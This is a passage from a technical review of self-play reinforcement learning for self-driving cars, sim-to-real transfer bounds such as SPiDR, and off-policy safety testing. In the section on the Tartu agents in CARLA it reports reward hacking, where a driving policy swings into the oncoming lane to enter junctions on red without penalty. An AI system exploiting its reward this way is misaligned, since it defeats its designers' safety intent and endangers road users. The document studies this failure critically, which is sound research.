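Gigaflow's most striking result is an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. The paper compares this with 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers and 24,800 kilometres per crash in a study of San Francisco. But the test ran in Gigaflow's own simulator, with less random disturbance than in training and with every road user set to put safety first. All the drivers ran the same policy, their average speed was only about 20 km/h, and none of them was texting, drunk or driving by different conventions. The result shows that the simulated traffic is stable, but it cannot support a comparison with human drivers on real roads because it is not a held-out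 test.

The CARLA result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Gigaflow's training maps are altered versions of CARLA's. The nuPlan and Waymax results are better evidence that the policy can drive in new places, because their maps come from real cities it had not encountered.

### More maps and more hazards

Training on more maps can greatly reduce collisions, though the benefit can level off. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play policies that trained on between 10 and 50,000 maps. The tests placed them among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the distance to the car ahead. The policy trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8 per cent of scenes. The rate fell to 28.9 per cent with 100 maps, 5.8 per cent with 1,000 and 3.2 per cent with 10,000.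 With 50,000 maps it was 3.8 per cent, which is no improvement given the margin of error.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the driving-software company Applied Intuition, adds other kinds of variety. It fills maps of real cities with randomly generated hazards, including parked cars, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and lanes closed by cones. Some of the other cars run the learned policy, and others follow IDM or a more elaborate rule-based planner. Like the Gigaflow policy, its policy learns without examples of human driving.

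In July 2026, Wu and colleagues' policy got the highest score on two nuPlan tests. On val14, which samples ordinary city driving, it scored 94.19 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow. On InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accident sites and jaywalkers to recorded scenes, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system. They used the same trained network for both tests but adjusted its driving-style settings for each. Rule-based planners tend to do well on only one of the two.

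Wu and colleagues attribute the InterPlan result to the policy having trained on similar scenes. The traffic in both tests also follows IDM, as does some of TerraZero's training traffic. Cones, which are new to the Tartu agent, are a configurable setting in TerraZero. The benchmark lead is therefore good evidence for anticipating hazards and adding them to the simulator, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle hazards that nobody anticipated. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, which are hard by design, the policy still caused a collision in at least 4 per cent.

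Wu and colleagues also tested how policies perform in places outside their training data. They trained five policies on different sources of maps and scored each on Waymo's recorded scenes and on four nuPlan cities. The scores depended on the test location and hardly at all on the training maps. A policy trained only on five synthetic CARLA towns came within 0.018 of the best average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, a policy trained only on American streets scored as well as one whose training included Singapore. Each comparison used about 100 scenes, so small differences mean little, but a large drop in scores from moving to a new city would have shown up.

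### When the other drivers change

New streets seem manageable for a driving policy trained by self-play, but new drivers are harder because self-play also produces the traffic in which the policy practises. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) built BehaviorBench, a test that keeps the scenes fixed and changes the surrounding drivers. They had noticed that existing tests reward very simple driving. On val14, for example, a planner that follows its lane and checks a few possible speeds for collisions beats several learned systems.

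BehaviorBench selects 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. The planner controls one car, and the rest of the traffic is one of eight kinds. A scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The table gives average scores for three of the eight kinds of traffic.

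| Planner | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | Among replayed human traffic | Change, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 | −38% |
| PDM (rule-based) | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 | −29% |
| IDM (rule-based) | 20.6 | 15.1 | 12.2 | −41% |
| SMART (imitates humans) | 33.8 | 28.1 | 38.3 | +13% |

The self-play policy scored 59 among copies of itself and 37 among replayed human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training partners, meaning it had learned habits that work only with them.

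This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the replayed cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. If the original driver sped through a gap and the planner waits, the car behind does not brake, and the planner may get hit or lose its chance to turn. Replay therefore penalises any departure from what the human did, including harmless ones. The two rule-based planners were never trained with other drivers, yet their scores fell by 29 and 41 per cent. SMART, a model that imitates recorded human drivers, did better in the replays, probably because it behaves more like the driver the surrounding cars were originally reacting to.

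IDM cars do react, and the self-play policy scored only 45 among them. But the rule-based planners PDM and IDM also scored 18 and 27 per cent lower among IDM cars than among self-play cars. Self-play cars may be easier for most planners to drive among, perhaps because they are good at avoiding collisions.

The collision rates are stronger evidence of overfitting than the scores. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the policy at intervals during 100 billion steps of training. Among copies of itself, it caused almost no collisions at any stage. Among IDM cars, its collision rate stayed about ten times as high and did not steadily improve, which suggests that more training would not fix the problem.

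These results do not refute Gigaflow. The policy in this test had a simple reward with fixed weights, so all its training partners had the same objective, and it trained for a tenth as many steps as Gigaflow. Distelzweig and colleagues say that Gigaflow's randomised drivers narrow the gap but require enormous training runs. Wu and colleagues did not run TerraZero on BehaviorBench, so TerraZero's high scores elsewhere do not show how it would perform in unfamiliar traffic. BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it cannot measure whether a policy obeys them.

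### The Tartu agents in another simulator

The Tartu project tests whether another team can reproduce Gigaflow's results. Sisask and colleagues used the same broad method, including randomised reward weights, but trained on a map of 436 kilometres of lanes in their own city. Their networks have about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. The network with a memory drove for 630 simulated years, and the Transformer drove for 57.

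In CARLA, both did badly. On one standard set of routes, their driving scores were 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. On another set they scored 18 and 23, compared with 92. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, so a low score can have several causes. The Transformer lost most of its points by running red lights, ignoring stop signs, leaving the road and failing to finish. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, with 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision over all the routes.

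Most of the red-light violations came from the difference in rules described earlier. The other 16 per cent were more worrying because they came from reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. In the Tartu simulator, the line that a car must not touch on red crosses only the lane that enters the junction. The policy had learned to swing into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

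Counting penalties in the original simulator would never have exposed this loophole, because the manoeuvre incurs none. CARLA exposed it because other people had written its rules. A held-out environment can therefore test the cost function as well as the policy, provided it does not share the training environment's mistakes. The loophole may not be the whole explanation, however. Sisask and colleagues believe Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few red lights.

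A count of stop-sign violations treats dangerous and harmless ones alike, so someone has to look at them one by one. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 such violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to respond to. In another 24 per cent, it stopped for traffic, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14 per cent created dangerous situations. The Tartu simulator gives no penalty for crossing a stop line, because most stop lines in the city belong to yield signs.

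They also tested pedestrian crossings on their own map. When a pedestrian stood waiting to cross, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car passed behind them in 71 per cent of scenes, stopped in 14 per cent and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent. The reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians. Passing closely behind a pedestrian is safe and efficient in the simulator, where people walk at constant speed along a fixed path, but a real pedestrian may stop, turn back or drop something.

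At first the policies made almost no progress in CARLA because its cars respond to steering and acceleration differently from those in training. A simple change, domain randomisation, made them usable. It randomly varied the strength of each command by up to 10 per cent during training.

### Attempts to close the gap

One response to BehaviorBench is to train the policy on the kinds of situations where it fails. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *CounterPlay*. They start with a policy that has trained for 100 billion steps and observe that most of its remaining failures are timeouts, in which the car waits for a gap until the episode ends. More of the same training mostly leaves this hesitation in place.

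Their method goes back to a moment before the failure and tries again with a different driving style. To choose the moment, it uses the policy's own running estimate of future reward, $V$:

$$V_{\text{thr}} = V_{\max} - \rho\,(V_{\max} - V_f)$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest estimate in the period before the failure, $V_f$ is the estimate at the failure, and $\rho$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the estimate peaked at 0.8 and was 0.2 at the failure, then $\rho = 0.5$ gives a threshold of 0.5. The method restarts from the latest saved moment at which the estimate was at or above the threshold, when success still looked possible.

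From there the simulator reruns the scene in the original style and in five set styles from cautious to aggressive. A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal safely and any other vehicle that crashes or leaves the road also did so, at the same time or earlier, in the original-style run. The winning retry must succeed again with new random numbers. Training then adjusts the policy to produce the successful behaviour in its normal style.

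With 1 per cent of the original amount of training, this produced the best BehaviorBench scores in all eight kinds of traffic. This impressive result shows that self-play can score higher than it did in May. But much of the gain comes from cars that no longer wait forever, which improves usefulness more than safety. The check on harm to others takes place in self-play traffic, and a human driver might not make room for a bolder car as readily as a copy of the policy does.

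Distelzweig and colleagues propose a hybrid planner instead. A rule-based planner, PDM, generates 15 possible trajectories and drives whenever at least one is acceptable. If every trajectory would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over, and a one-second forecast screens its preferred actions. The hybrid scored 74 among self-play cars and 52 in replayed traffic. Both scores are well above the self-play policy's, but the 29 per cent drop between them, the same as for PDM alone, shows that the hybrid's performance still depends on how the other cars behave.

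Developers can also train a policy on a map of the city where it will drive. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes NOMAD, which adapts a policy by self-play on the target city's map and needs no recordings of drivers there. This is attractive for a company that has a map but no fleet. TerraZero's results in Singapore suggest that a policy with sufficiently varied training may need this step less. The Tartu agents trained on the correct map but still followed their own conventions for giving way, because a map can teach a policy the street layout but not how local people drive.

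Recordings of human driving address that problem more directly. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and its method rewards the policy for driving as a model of human drivers would. A small amount of data may be enough to help. In the experiment with different numbers of maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving to 100 maps cut the rate of at-fault collisions among IDM cars from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8 per cent.

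### From simulators to real cars

All the driving results so far come from simulators, and in most of them the policy receives the positions of other road users directly instead of inferring them from camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say nobody should make claims about self-play in the physical world until someone has applied methods for transferring policies from simulation. Wu and colleagues list tyre friction, suspension and aerodynamics among the differences between simulation and reality that randomisation has not fully resolved.

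Companies are nevertheless investing in the approach. Plus uses self-play to train its autonomous trucks because the most dangerous encounters are so rare that a person can drive for years without meeting a particular one, according to its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Applied Intuition developed TerraZero, researchers from Bosch worked on BehaviorBench, and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, partly funded CounterPlay. These projects show that the industry considers reinforcement learning useful for training, but not how much of the driving in any commercial vehicle comes from a policy trained this way, or how safe such a policy is.

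Researchers at Toyota found that reinforcement learning can make a driving system worse while its score improves. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, took a planner that other researchers had released and adapted it to a new vehicle, using recordings from 13.2 kilometres of city-centre driving. They held out whole street blocks for the test, with a buffer zone around them. They first trained the planner to imitate the recorded drivers, then used reinforcement learning with a standard driving score as the reward.

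The score on planned trajectories rose from 0.698 to 0.809 in open-loop testing, which grades each plan without having the car carry it out. But in closed-loop tests, where every action affects what happens next, the success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent and collisions rose from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to a mismatch between the reward and the way the car drives. The reward is based on the whole planned trajectory, but the car follows only the first part before replanning. Driving slightly too fast in that first part barely affects the reward. The car repeats the error with each new plan, and its speed builds up.

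One solution is to carry out a series of plans during training and grade the resulting drive. The planner receives the speed and position that its own earlier plans produced, along with the original camera images. The reward also favours changes of speed within the range of human drivers. The success rate rose to 95.2 per cent.

Even these closed-loop tests used generated video of the streets, and no real car responded to the planner's commands. A failure rate of about one test in twenty would also be far too high for a public road. But the comparison is useful to anyone who has to approve an update, because a developer who checked only the open-loop score would have chosen the planner with nearly three times as many collisions.

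## Training against a range of possible worlds

The Tartu policies became usable in CARLA once their designers randomly varied the strength of each command during training. This was a small example of domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters. Nobody knows exactly how a real car will respond, so engineers train the policy on a range of responses and hope it includes the real one. How strong a safety guarantee this provides depends on whether the policy must be safe on average across the range or everywhere in it, and on what the range leaves out.

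### Safe on average or safe in the worst case

An engineer chooses which parameters to vary and how far. For a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, vary the cabinet's mass by 20 per cent either way and the drawer's damping by 50 per cent, and delay commands by up to two steps. Write $\xi$ for one random draw of all the parameters and $P_\xi$ for the transition probabilities of the resulting simulator. With $J_r$ for expected reward and $J_c$ for expected cost, the CMDP becomes

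$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_r(\pi;P_\xi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_c(\pi;P_\xi)\big] \le d$$

The limit now applies to an average over simulators, so a policy can meet it while exceeding it in some of them. The earlier policy collided in 2 per cent of wet episodes, ten times its limit of 0.002, but still met the limit on average because only 5 per cent of its training episodes were wet.

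A robust Markov decision process replaces the average with the worst case over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 2005 by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. With a cost limit added, the problem is

$$\text{maximise } \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi;P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi;P) \le d$$

If the real transition probabilities belong to $\mathcal{P}$, a policy that satisfies this constraint also meets the limit in the real world. The wet simulators alone would make the policy in the example fail the constraint.

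Worst-case training is harder to carry out than domain randomisation, because the software has to search for the worst simulator as well as the best policy, and the simulator with the lowest reward may not have the highest cost. According to *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), such methods also usually require substantial changes to the training software. Domain randomisation needs little more than a random number generator, and it has become the standard tool.

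### How small errors add up over a ride

Both approaches depend on how far a simulator can be from the real world before a safety result stops carrying over. A simple bound gives this distance in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of outcomes. Suppose this difference is at most $e$ for every state and action.

Now imagine the simulator and the world side by side, starting in the same state under the same policy. At each decision, their outcome probabilities overlap by at least $1-e$, so we can pair the random draws so that both move to the same next state with at least that probability. The chance that they are still together after $H$ decisions is at least $(1-e)^H$. Therefore

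$$\Pr(\text{they diverge within } H \text{ decisions}) \le 1-(1-e)^H \le He$$

Each decision adds at most $e$ to the chance that the simulated and real runs diverge, so the chance that they diverge within $H$ decisions is at most $He$. Until they diverge, any crash happens in both. The crash probability on the road is therefore at most the crash probability in the simulator plus $He$.

A 15-minute ride at ten decisions a second has $H = 9{,}000$. The illustrative fleet has a limit of two crashes per million rides. If the policy never crashes in simulation, the whole allowance can go to the simulation gap, and $e$ must be at most $0.000002/9{,}000$, or about two in ten billion.

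No driving simulator is accurate enough for an $e$ of two in ten billion. Suppose the car's next position varies randomly with a spread of one centimetre, both in the simulator and in the world. The simulator's average position could then be off by only about six trillionths of a metre, less than a tenth of the width of an atom. With a more plausible $e$ of one in ten thousand, the bound on the added crash risk is 59 per cent.

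Measuring $e$ this finely would be no easier than measuring the crash rate. To show that even one particular discrepancy occurs in fewer than two in ten billion decisions, a fleet would need to make about 14 billion decisions without it occurring. That would take 1.5 million rides, as many as testing the crash limit directly.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same overlap argument to sharpen a result that Kearns and Singh published in 2002. With a cost of up to 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.02$, the older formula lets the expected costs in two models differ by 198, although neither can exceed 100. The sharper formula gives 66. Better mathematics cannot tighten this bound further, because Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of models that reaches it exactly. In one model, a state always leads back to itself. In the other, it leads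 with probability $e$ to a second state with no way back. A hazard that the simulator omits, and that can occur at any decision, has this form. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from better ways of learning simulators.

The bound is also pessimistic because it counts every divergence as a crash, although most are harmless. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot moved from simulation to a laboratory with the same layout. Its success rate fell from 98.3 to 90.0 per cent, but its safety rate was almost the same, at 99.1 per cent in simulation and 99.2 per cent over 500 real trials. A cautious policy can tolerate many small errors when the world resembles its training model. But 500 trials are far too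 few to detect risks of a few in a million.

### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", is a method by As and colleagues that aims for a worst-case guarantee while keeping the convenience of domain randomisation. It measures the gap between simulator and reality by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. If two models predict exact positions a millimetre apart, their Wasserstein distance is one millimetre, but their total variation distance is the maximum possible.

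Write $W_\xi(s,a)$ for this distance between simulator $\xi$ and the world after action $a$ in state $s$, and $P^*$ for the real transition probabilities. Their lemma is

$$J_c(\pi;P^*) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_c(\pi;P_\xi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_c}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big]$$

The left side is the real expected cost. The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation, and the second is the most that the mismatch can add. The inner average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulator $\xi$. The constant $L_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost per unit of distance between two states. Each decision puts the simulated car slightly in the wrong place, which changes its expected future cost by at most $L_c$ times the error. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ adds up these changes over time.

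For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$, the average position error is one millimetre, and $L_c$ is 0.1 crashes per metre, the mismatch can add about 0.01 to the expected cost, ten times a limit of 0.001. On a real street $L_c$ could be much larger, because a few centimetres can separate a safe pass from a collision with a lorry.

SPiDR moves the mismatch into the cost function. In its ideal form, the agent trains on

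$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L_c}{1-\gamma}\,\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a)$$

As and colleagues prove that if the average of this penalised cost over the simulators stays within $d$, the real expected cost does too. The proof is short because the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term in the lemma.

The theorem assumes that $L_c$ exists for every policy, that the mismatch is finite, and that at least one policy can meet the penalised limit. It also assumes that the simulator and the world have the same states, actions, cost rule and starting situations. The theorem relaxes only one part of the closed-world assumption, the requirement that transitions be the same in training and use, so it does not cover a dirty camera or a wrong cost function.

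### How the algorithm estimates the mismatch

Nobody can calculate $W_\xi$ without data from the real system, so the algorithm uses disagreement among simulators instead. It changes ordinary domain randomisation in only a few places:

1. Draw a batch of simulators and run the current policy in each.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to $n$ further simulators and collect a predicted next state from each.
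3. Calculate the variance of the predictions for each state variable, and add these variances to get $v(s,a)$.
4. Record the cost of the step as $c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Train the policy on the penalised costs with any method for solving CMDPs.

Suppose the simulators differ in tyre grip. On a straight road at low speed, they all predict nearly the same next position, so the penalty is close to zero. In a fast bend, some predict that the car will hold the road and others predict that it will slide, so the penalty is large and the policy learns not to take the bend that fast. As and colleagues tested different numbers of simulators on three simulated tasks. Eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and the extra predictions added little to the training time.

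### Results on robots and in simulation

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the cost of a collision grew with its kinetic energy. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, with a cost of 1 for every time step in which a leg joint entered the outer quarter of its range. The team trained five policies per method entirely in simulation, then tested each policy five times on the real car or ten times on the real Go1.

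Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. SPiDR's policies met it on both machines, and earned more reward than the others on the car because they drove more slowly and did not overshoot the goal. These are good results on real hardware, though a motion-capture system supplied the car's position and there were very few trials by the standards of road safety.

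SPiDR and plain randomisation were also compared on six simulated tasks in which the test environment differed from every training environment. Plain randomisation exceeded the limit in all six, while SPiDR always stayed within it. In one task, the training simulators left out the forces between tyre and ground, which the test simulator included.

Chen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on SPiDR, later compared it with plain randomisation on the drawer task. They found that policies trained with either method opened the drawer equally well, but the SPiDR policy stayed within its cost budget in 84 per cent of episodes, while the plain randomisation policy did so in none.

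Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, tested it on a Safety Gym task and on a driving task in which a car controls its speed while following a human-driven car. Their "deployment" environments were also simulated, but were outside the training range. Each cell gives the average cost in deployment, with the reward in brackets.

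| Training method | Safety Gym (limit 10) | Driving (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 29.6 (91) | 31.0 (284) |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 (83) | 21.6 (405) |
| SPiDR | 11.2 (43) | 18.5 (280) |
| Han and Feng's method | 8.9 (50) | 16.8 (365) |

SPiDR had a much lower cost than plain randomisation, but it still slightly exceeded the limit on the Safety Gym task and lost much of the reward on both tasks. Han and Feng report that its agent sometimes stopped moving. Their own method uses data collected after deployment to infer which environment it is in. It starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves.

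### Where practice departs from the theorem

The safety theorem covers a penalty based on the true mismatch, and the software uses $\lambda v$. As and colleagues connect the two with a further result. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a) \le k_1\,v(s,a) + k_2\,\varepsilon + R_n$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants, and $R_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of simulators grows. The term $k_2\,\varepsilon$ does not shrink, because $\varepsilon$ is an assumed limit on how far the real transition probabilities are from the simulators' combined predictions. As and colleagues also assume that $v$ never falls below some minimum, so a large enough $\lambda$ can cover every term. But the right $\lambda$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $L_c$, which are unknown before deployment.

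In their simulated tests, where they could measure the true gap, $\lambda v$ was large enough in all six tasks. On the real machines they chose $\lambda$ partly by experiment, starting with a value that made the penalty about as large as the cost itself and lowering it until the measured real cost came close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the initial value is high enough, and that real data are then needed only to improve performance. This is reasonable for a toy-sized car in an empty arena, but a taxi would need proof that the initial value is high enough, because the first test of it would be on a street.

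*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) makes the related objection that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and its assumed range of worlds, but does not certify a particular policy in the actual environment.

### What every simulator leaves out

Disagreement among simulators is a poor measure of their mismatch with the real world when they all share the same error. For example, if none of them can represent cones that close a lane, they will all predict that the car continues along that lane as if it were open, however many simulators are drawn with different tyres, brakes and delays. They will differ only slightly, about the car's exact position, so the penalty for disagreement will be small where the prediction is most wrong.

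The assumption about $\varepsilon$ excludes this case. As and colleagues measure that distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if an event that is possible in the world has zero probability in every simulator. This is true of any strictly novel event, so no finite $\varepsilon$ exists and the result does not apply. They also acknowledge that the variance underestimates any mismatch if the predictions collapse to a single point, though they consider this unlikely because real systems are noisy. But adding the same noise to every simulator raises the penalty without revealing what all the simulators omit.

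An example in their appendix shows that even a small error shared by every simulator can lead training to choose an unsafe action. An agent chooses once between a bold and a cautious action. Either can lead to a state that earns reward and incurs cost forever, or to a state with neither. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and the cautious one with probability 0.50. The real probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, and the limit allows at most 0.55. Training picks the bold action because it earns more reward and meets the limit in the simulators, but only the cautious action meets the limit in reality.

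As and colleagues use this example to argue against domain randomisation, but its simulators are all identical, so worst-case training over them would fail too. The variance of the next state is 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one, so SPiDR's penalty is slightly larger for the cautious action. A penalty of the right size could still exclude the bold action by making the whole limit stricter, but the engineer would have to know about the missing five percentage points to choose that size.

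The race car that coped with tyre forces absent from its training is evidence on the other side. The training simulators differed on the effect of the throttle, and the penalty for those differences favours slower driving, which also reduces the tyre forces. A method can protect against something its simulators omit when the caution it learns for another reason happens to help. Slowing down helps with many problems on a road, including some that nobody has thought of, but it does not help a car that stops in the path of an ambulance because no simulator contained one.

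### Wider ranges and their price

Randomising more of the training environment can help with factors whose real values are uncertain, such as grip. Engineers can turn any hazard they can name into a parameter, as with the cones in TerraZero, and a wide enough range might cover some hazards that nobody named. But a wider range does not help if the policy only has to be safe on average over it. When As and colleagues widened the race car's throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy trained with plain domain randomisation remained unsafe in their test simulator.

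In the real-car experiment, they also tried tightening the training limit without a disagreement penalty. Even with a training limit of zero, the policy exceeded the real limit, partly because training never met the zero limit. A uniform margin also penalises states that the simulators predict well as much as those they predict badly.

Worst-case training over a wide range can be safe, but it makes the policy drive more slowly. Suppose the range of friction coefficients extends down to 0.18, the figure for ice, and the policy cannot tell how slippery the road is. If it brakes at no more than 4 m/s², like the Tartu policy, it needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road. To stop within the same distance on ice, it must drive at no more than 33 km/h, and it must keep to that limit even when the road is dry. In a bend of 20-metre radius, its limit falls from about 42 km/h to 21 km/h.

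A policy that can infer the grip from recent movements largely avoids this drawback, which makes Han and Feng's approach attractive. They prove that the extra cost after deployment is at most a constant times the error in the agent's estimate of its environment. The proof requires the real environment to fall within the training distribution, so it covers an unfamiliar mixture of known conditions but not a new kind of hazard. It also assumes the environment stays fixed, and Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as from dry to icy pavement, to future work.

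As with hard guarantees, if the range includes drivers who ram other cars, there may be no policy that meets the limit. SPiDR's theorem then does not apply. In that case, As and colleagues recommend improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system. Removing such drivers from the range, much as "legal safety" does, can make the problem solvable again, but the guarantee then no longer covers them.

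Large comparisons suggest that robust training helps but does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust and six standard methods under 220 altered conditions, scaling rewards so that 100 is a reference score for each task. From the mildest changes to the most severe, both groups' scores fell, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

### Transfer from a simplified model

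A bound is easier to use when engineers know what the training model leaves out. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) study machines with an inner part that drives an outer part. A quadrotor drone's tilt, for example, determines how its position changes, but its position does not affect its tilt. They train a policy on a simplified model in which the drone tilts immediately to any commanded angle. In the full model, a conventional controller tilts the drone towards that angle, with some delay and error.

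Suppose the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least $1-\delta$. On the full system,

$$\Pr(\text{safe throughout}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tracking error, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ measures how much new error a change of command creates. $D$ limits the total change in commands over the whole run, and $L$ converts tracking error into total variation. The proof adds up the mismatch at each step, as in the bound $He$, but old tracking errors shrink over time, so their sum stays finite even over a long run. Engineers can improve the guarantee with a faster controller or a policy that changes its commands more gently.

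Rabiei and colleagues simulated flying the drone from 100 starting positions with each controller setting. It left the safe region only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, but 100 flights per setting cannot rule out rare failures with the other settings.

The formula is less helpful for a taxi, which keeps steering for the whole ride. If the commanded steering angle changes by an average of 0.001 radians per decision, $D$ reaches 9 over 9,000 decisions. With $L = 1$, $e_0 = 0$ and $\beta = 1-\alpha$, values chosen for illustration, the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of safety is below zero. The theorem also assumes that the simplified model predicts the drone's movement exactly whenever its tilt matches the command. It therefore bounds the error from a simplification the engineers chose, but does not cover a gust of wind missing from both models.

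## Approving a new policy from road data before it drives

A company that already has a safe policy on the road can use the trips it records every day to estimate how often a new policy would have crashed on the same streets, and switch to the new policy only if that estimate is low enough. Because the estimate comes from real trips, which include conditions that simulators miss, such as gusts of wind, errors in the simulator that trained the new policy no longer threaten safety. However, the test needs a great deal of data, and it assumes that the road stays as it was when the company recorded the trips.

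### Reweighting old trips

A plain average over the old trips describes only the old policy, because the candidate makes different choices. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting a trip more heavily if the candidate would have been more likely than the old policy to make the same decisions, and less heavily if it would have been less likely.

Suppose a car is waiting to turn onto a main road. The old policy goes with probability 0.2 and waits with probability 0.8, while the candidate goes with probability 0.4 and waits with probability 0.6. A decision to go has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a decision to wait has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If going leads to a crash 1 per cent of the time and waiting never does, 10,000 trips under the old policy include about 2,000 in which the car goes, and about 20 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 2, so the estimate for the candidate is 40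 crashes per 10,000 trips, or 0.4 per cent. This matches the candidate's true crash rate, which is 0.4 times 1 per cent.

Over several decisions the weights multiply. If the car meets this situation three times and goes, waits and goes, the trip's weight is 2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3. If it waits all three times, the weight is 0.42. Write $\pi$ for the old policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the candidate. The weight after decision $t$ is

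$$w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi(a_i|s_i)}$$

The transition probabilities are the same for both policies because the road is the same, so they cancel in the division, and the formula can be computed without a model of tyres, pedestrians or wind. The average weight over all the old policy's trips is exactly 1.

The old policy has to choose its actions at random, and the company has to know the probability of each action. If the old policy never chooses to go in some situation, its trips contain no information about what happens to a car that does.

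### From one safety test to many

An estimate from 10,000 trips can be too high by luck. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added a confidence bound, which earlier estimates of this kind had lacked. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, used the bound to decide whether to accept a new policy. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the trips to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. Without this split, an engineer who tried many candidates on the same trips would tend to pick one that was just lucky. The algorithm returns the candidate only if the lower bound on its performance reaches a level the user sets, and otherwise reports "no solution found".

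Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In this exercise, the rigorous version of the test could approve an improvement after 900 trips. An approximate version, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50 trips in some experiments. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy in under 0.6 per cent of Mountain Car trials, while the permitted rate was 5 per cent.

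These tests measured reward. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to any harm that a user can measure. They called the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. A Seldonian algorithm $a$ takes data $D$ and returns a solution $a(D)$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

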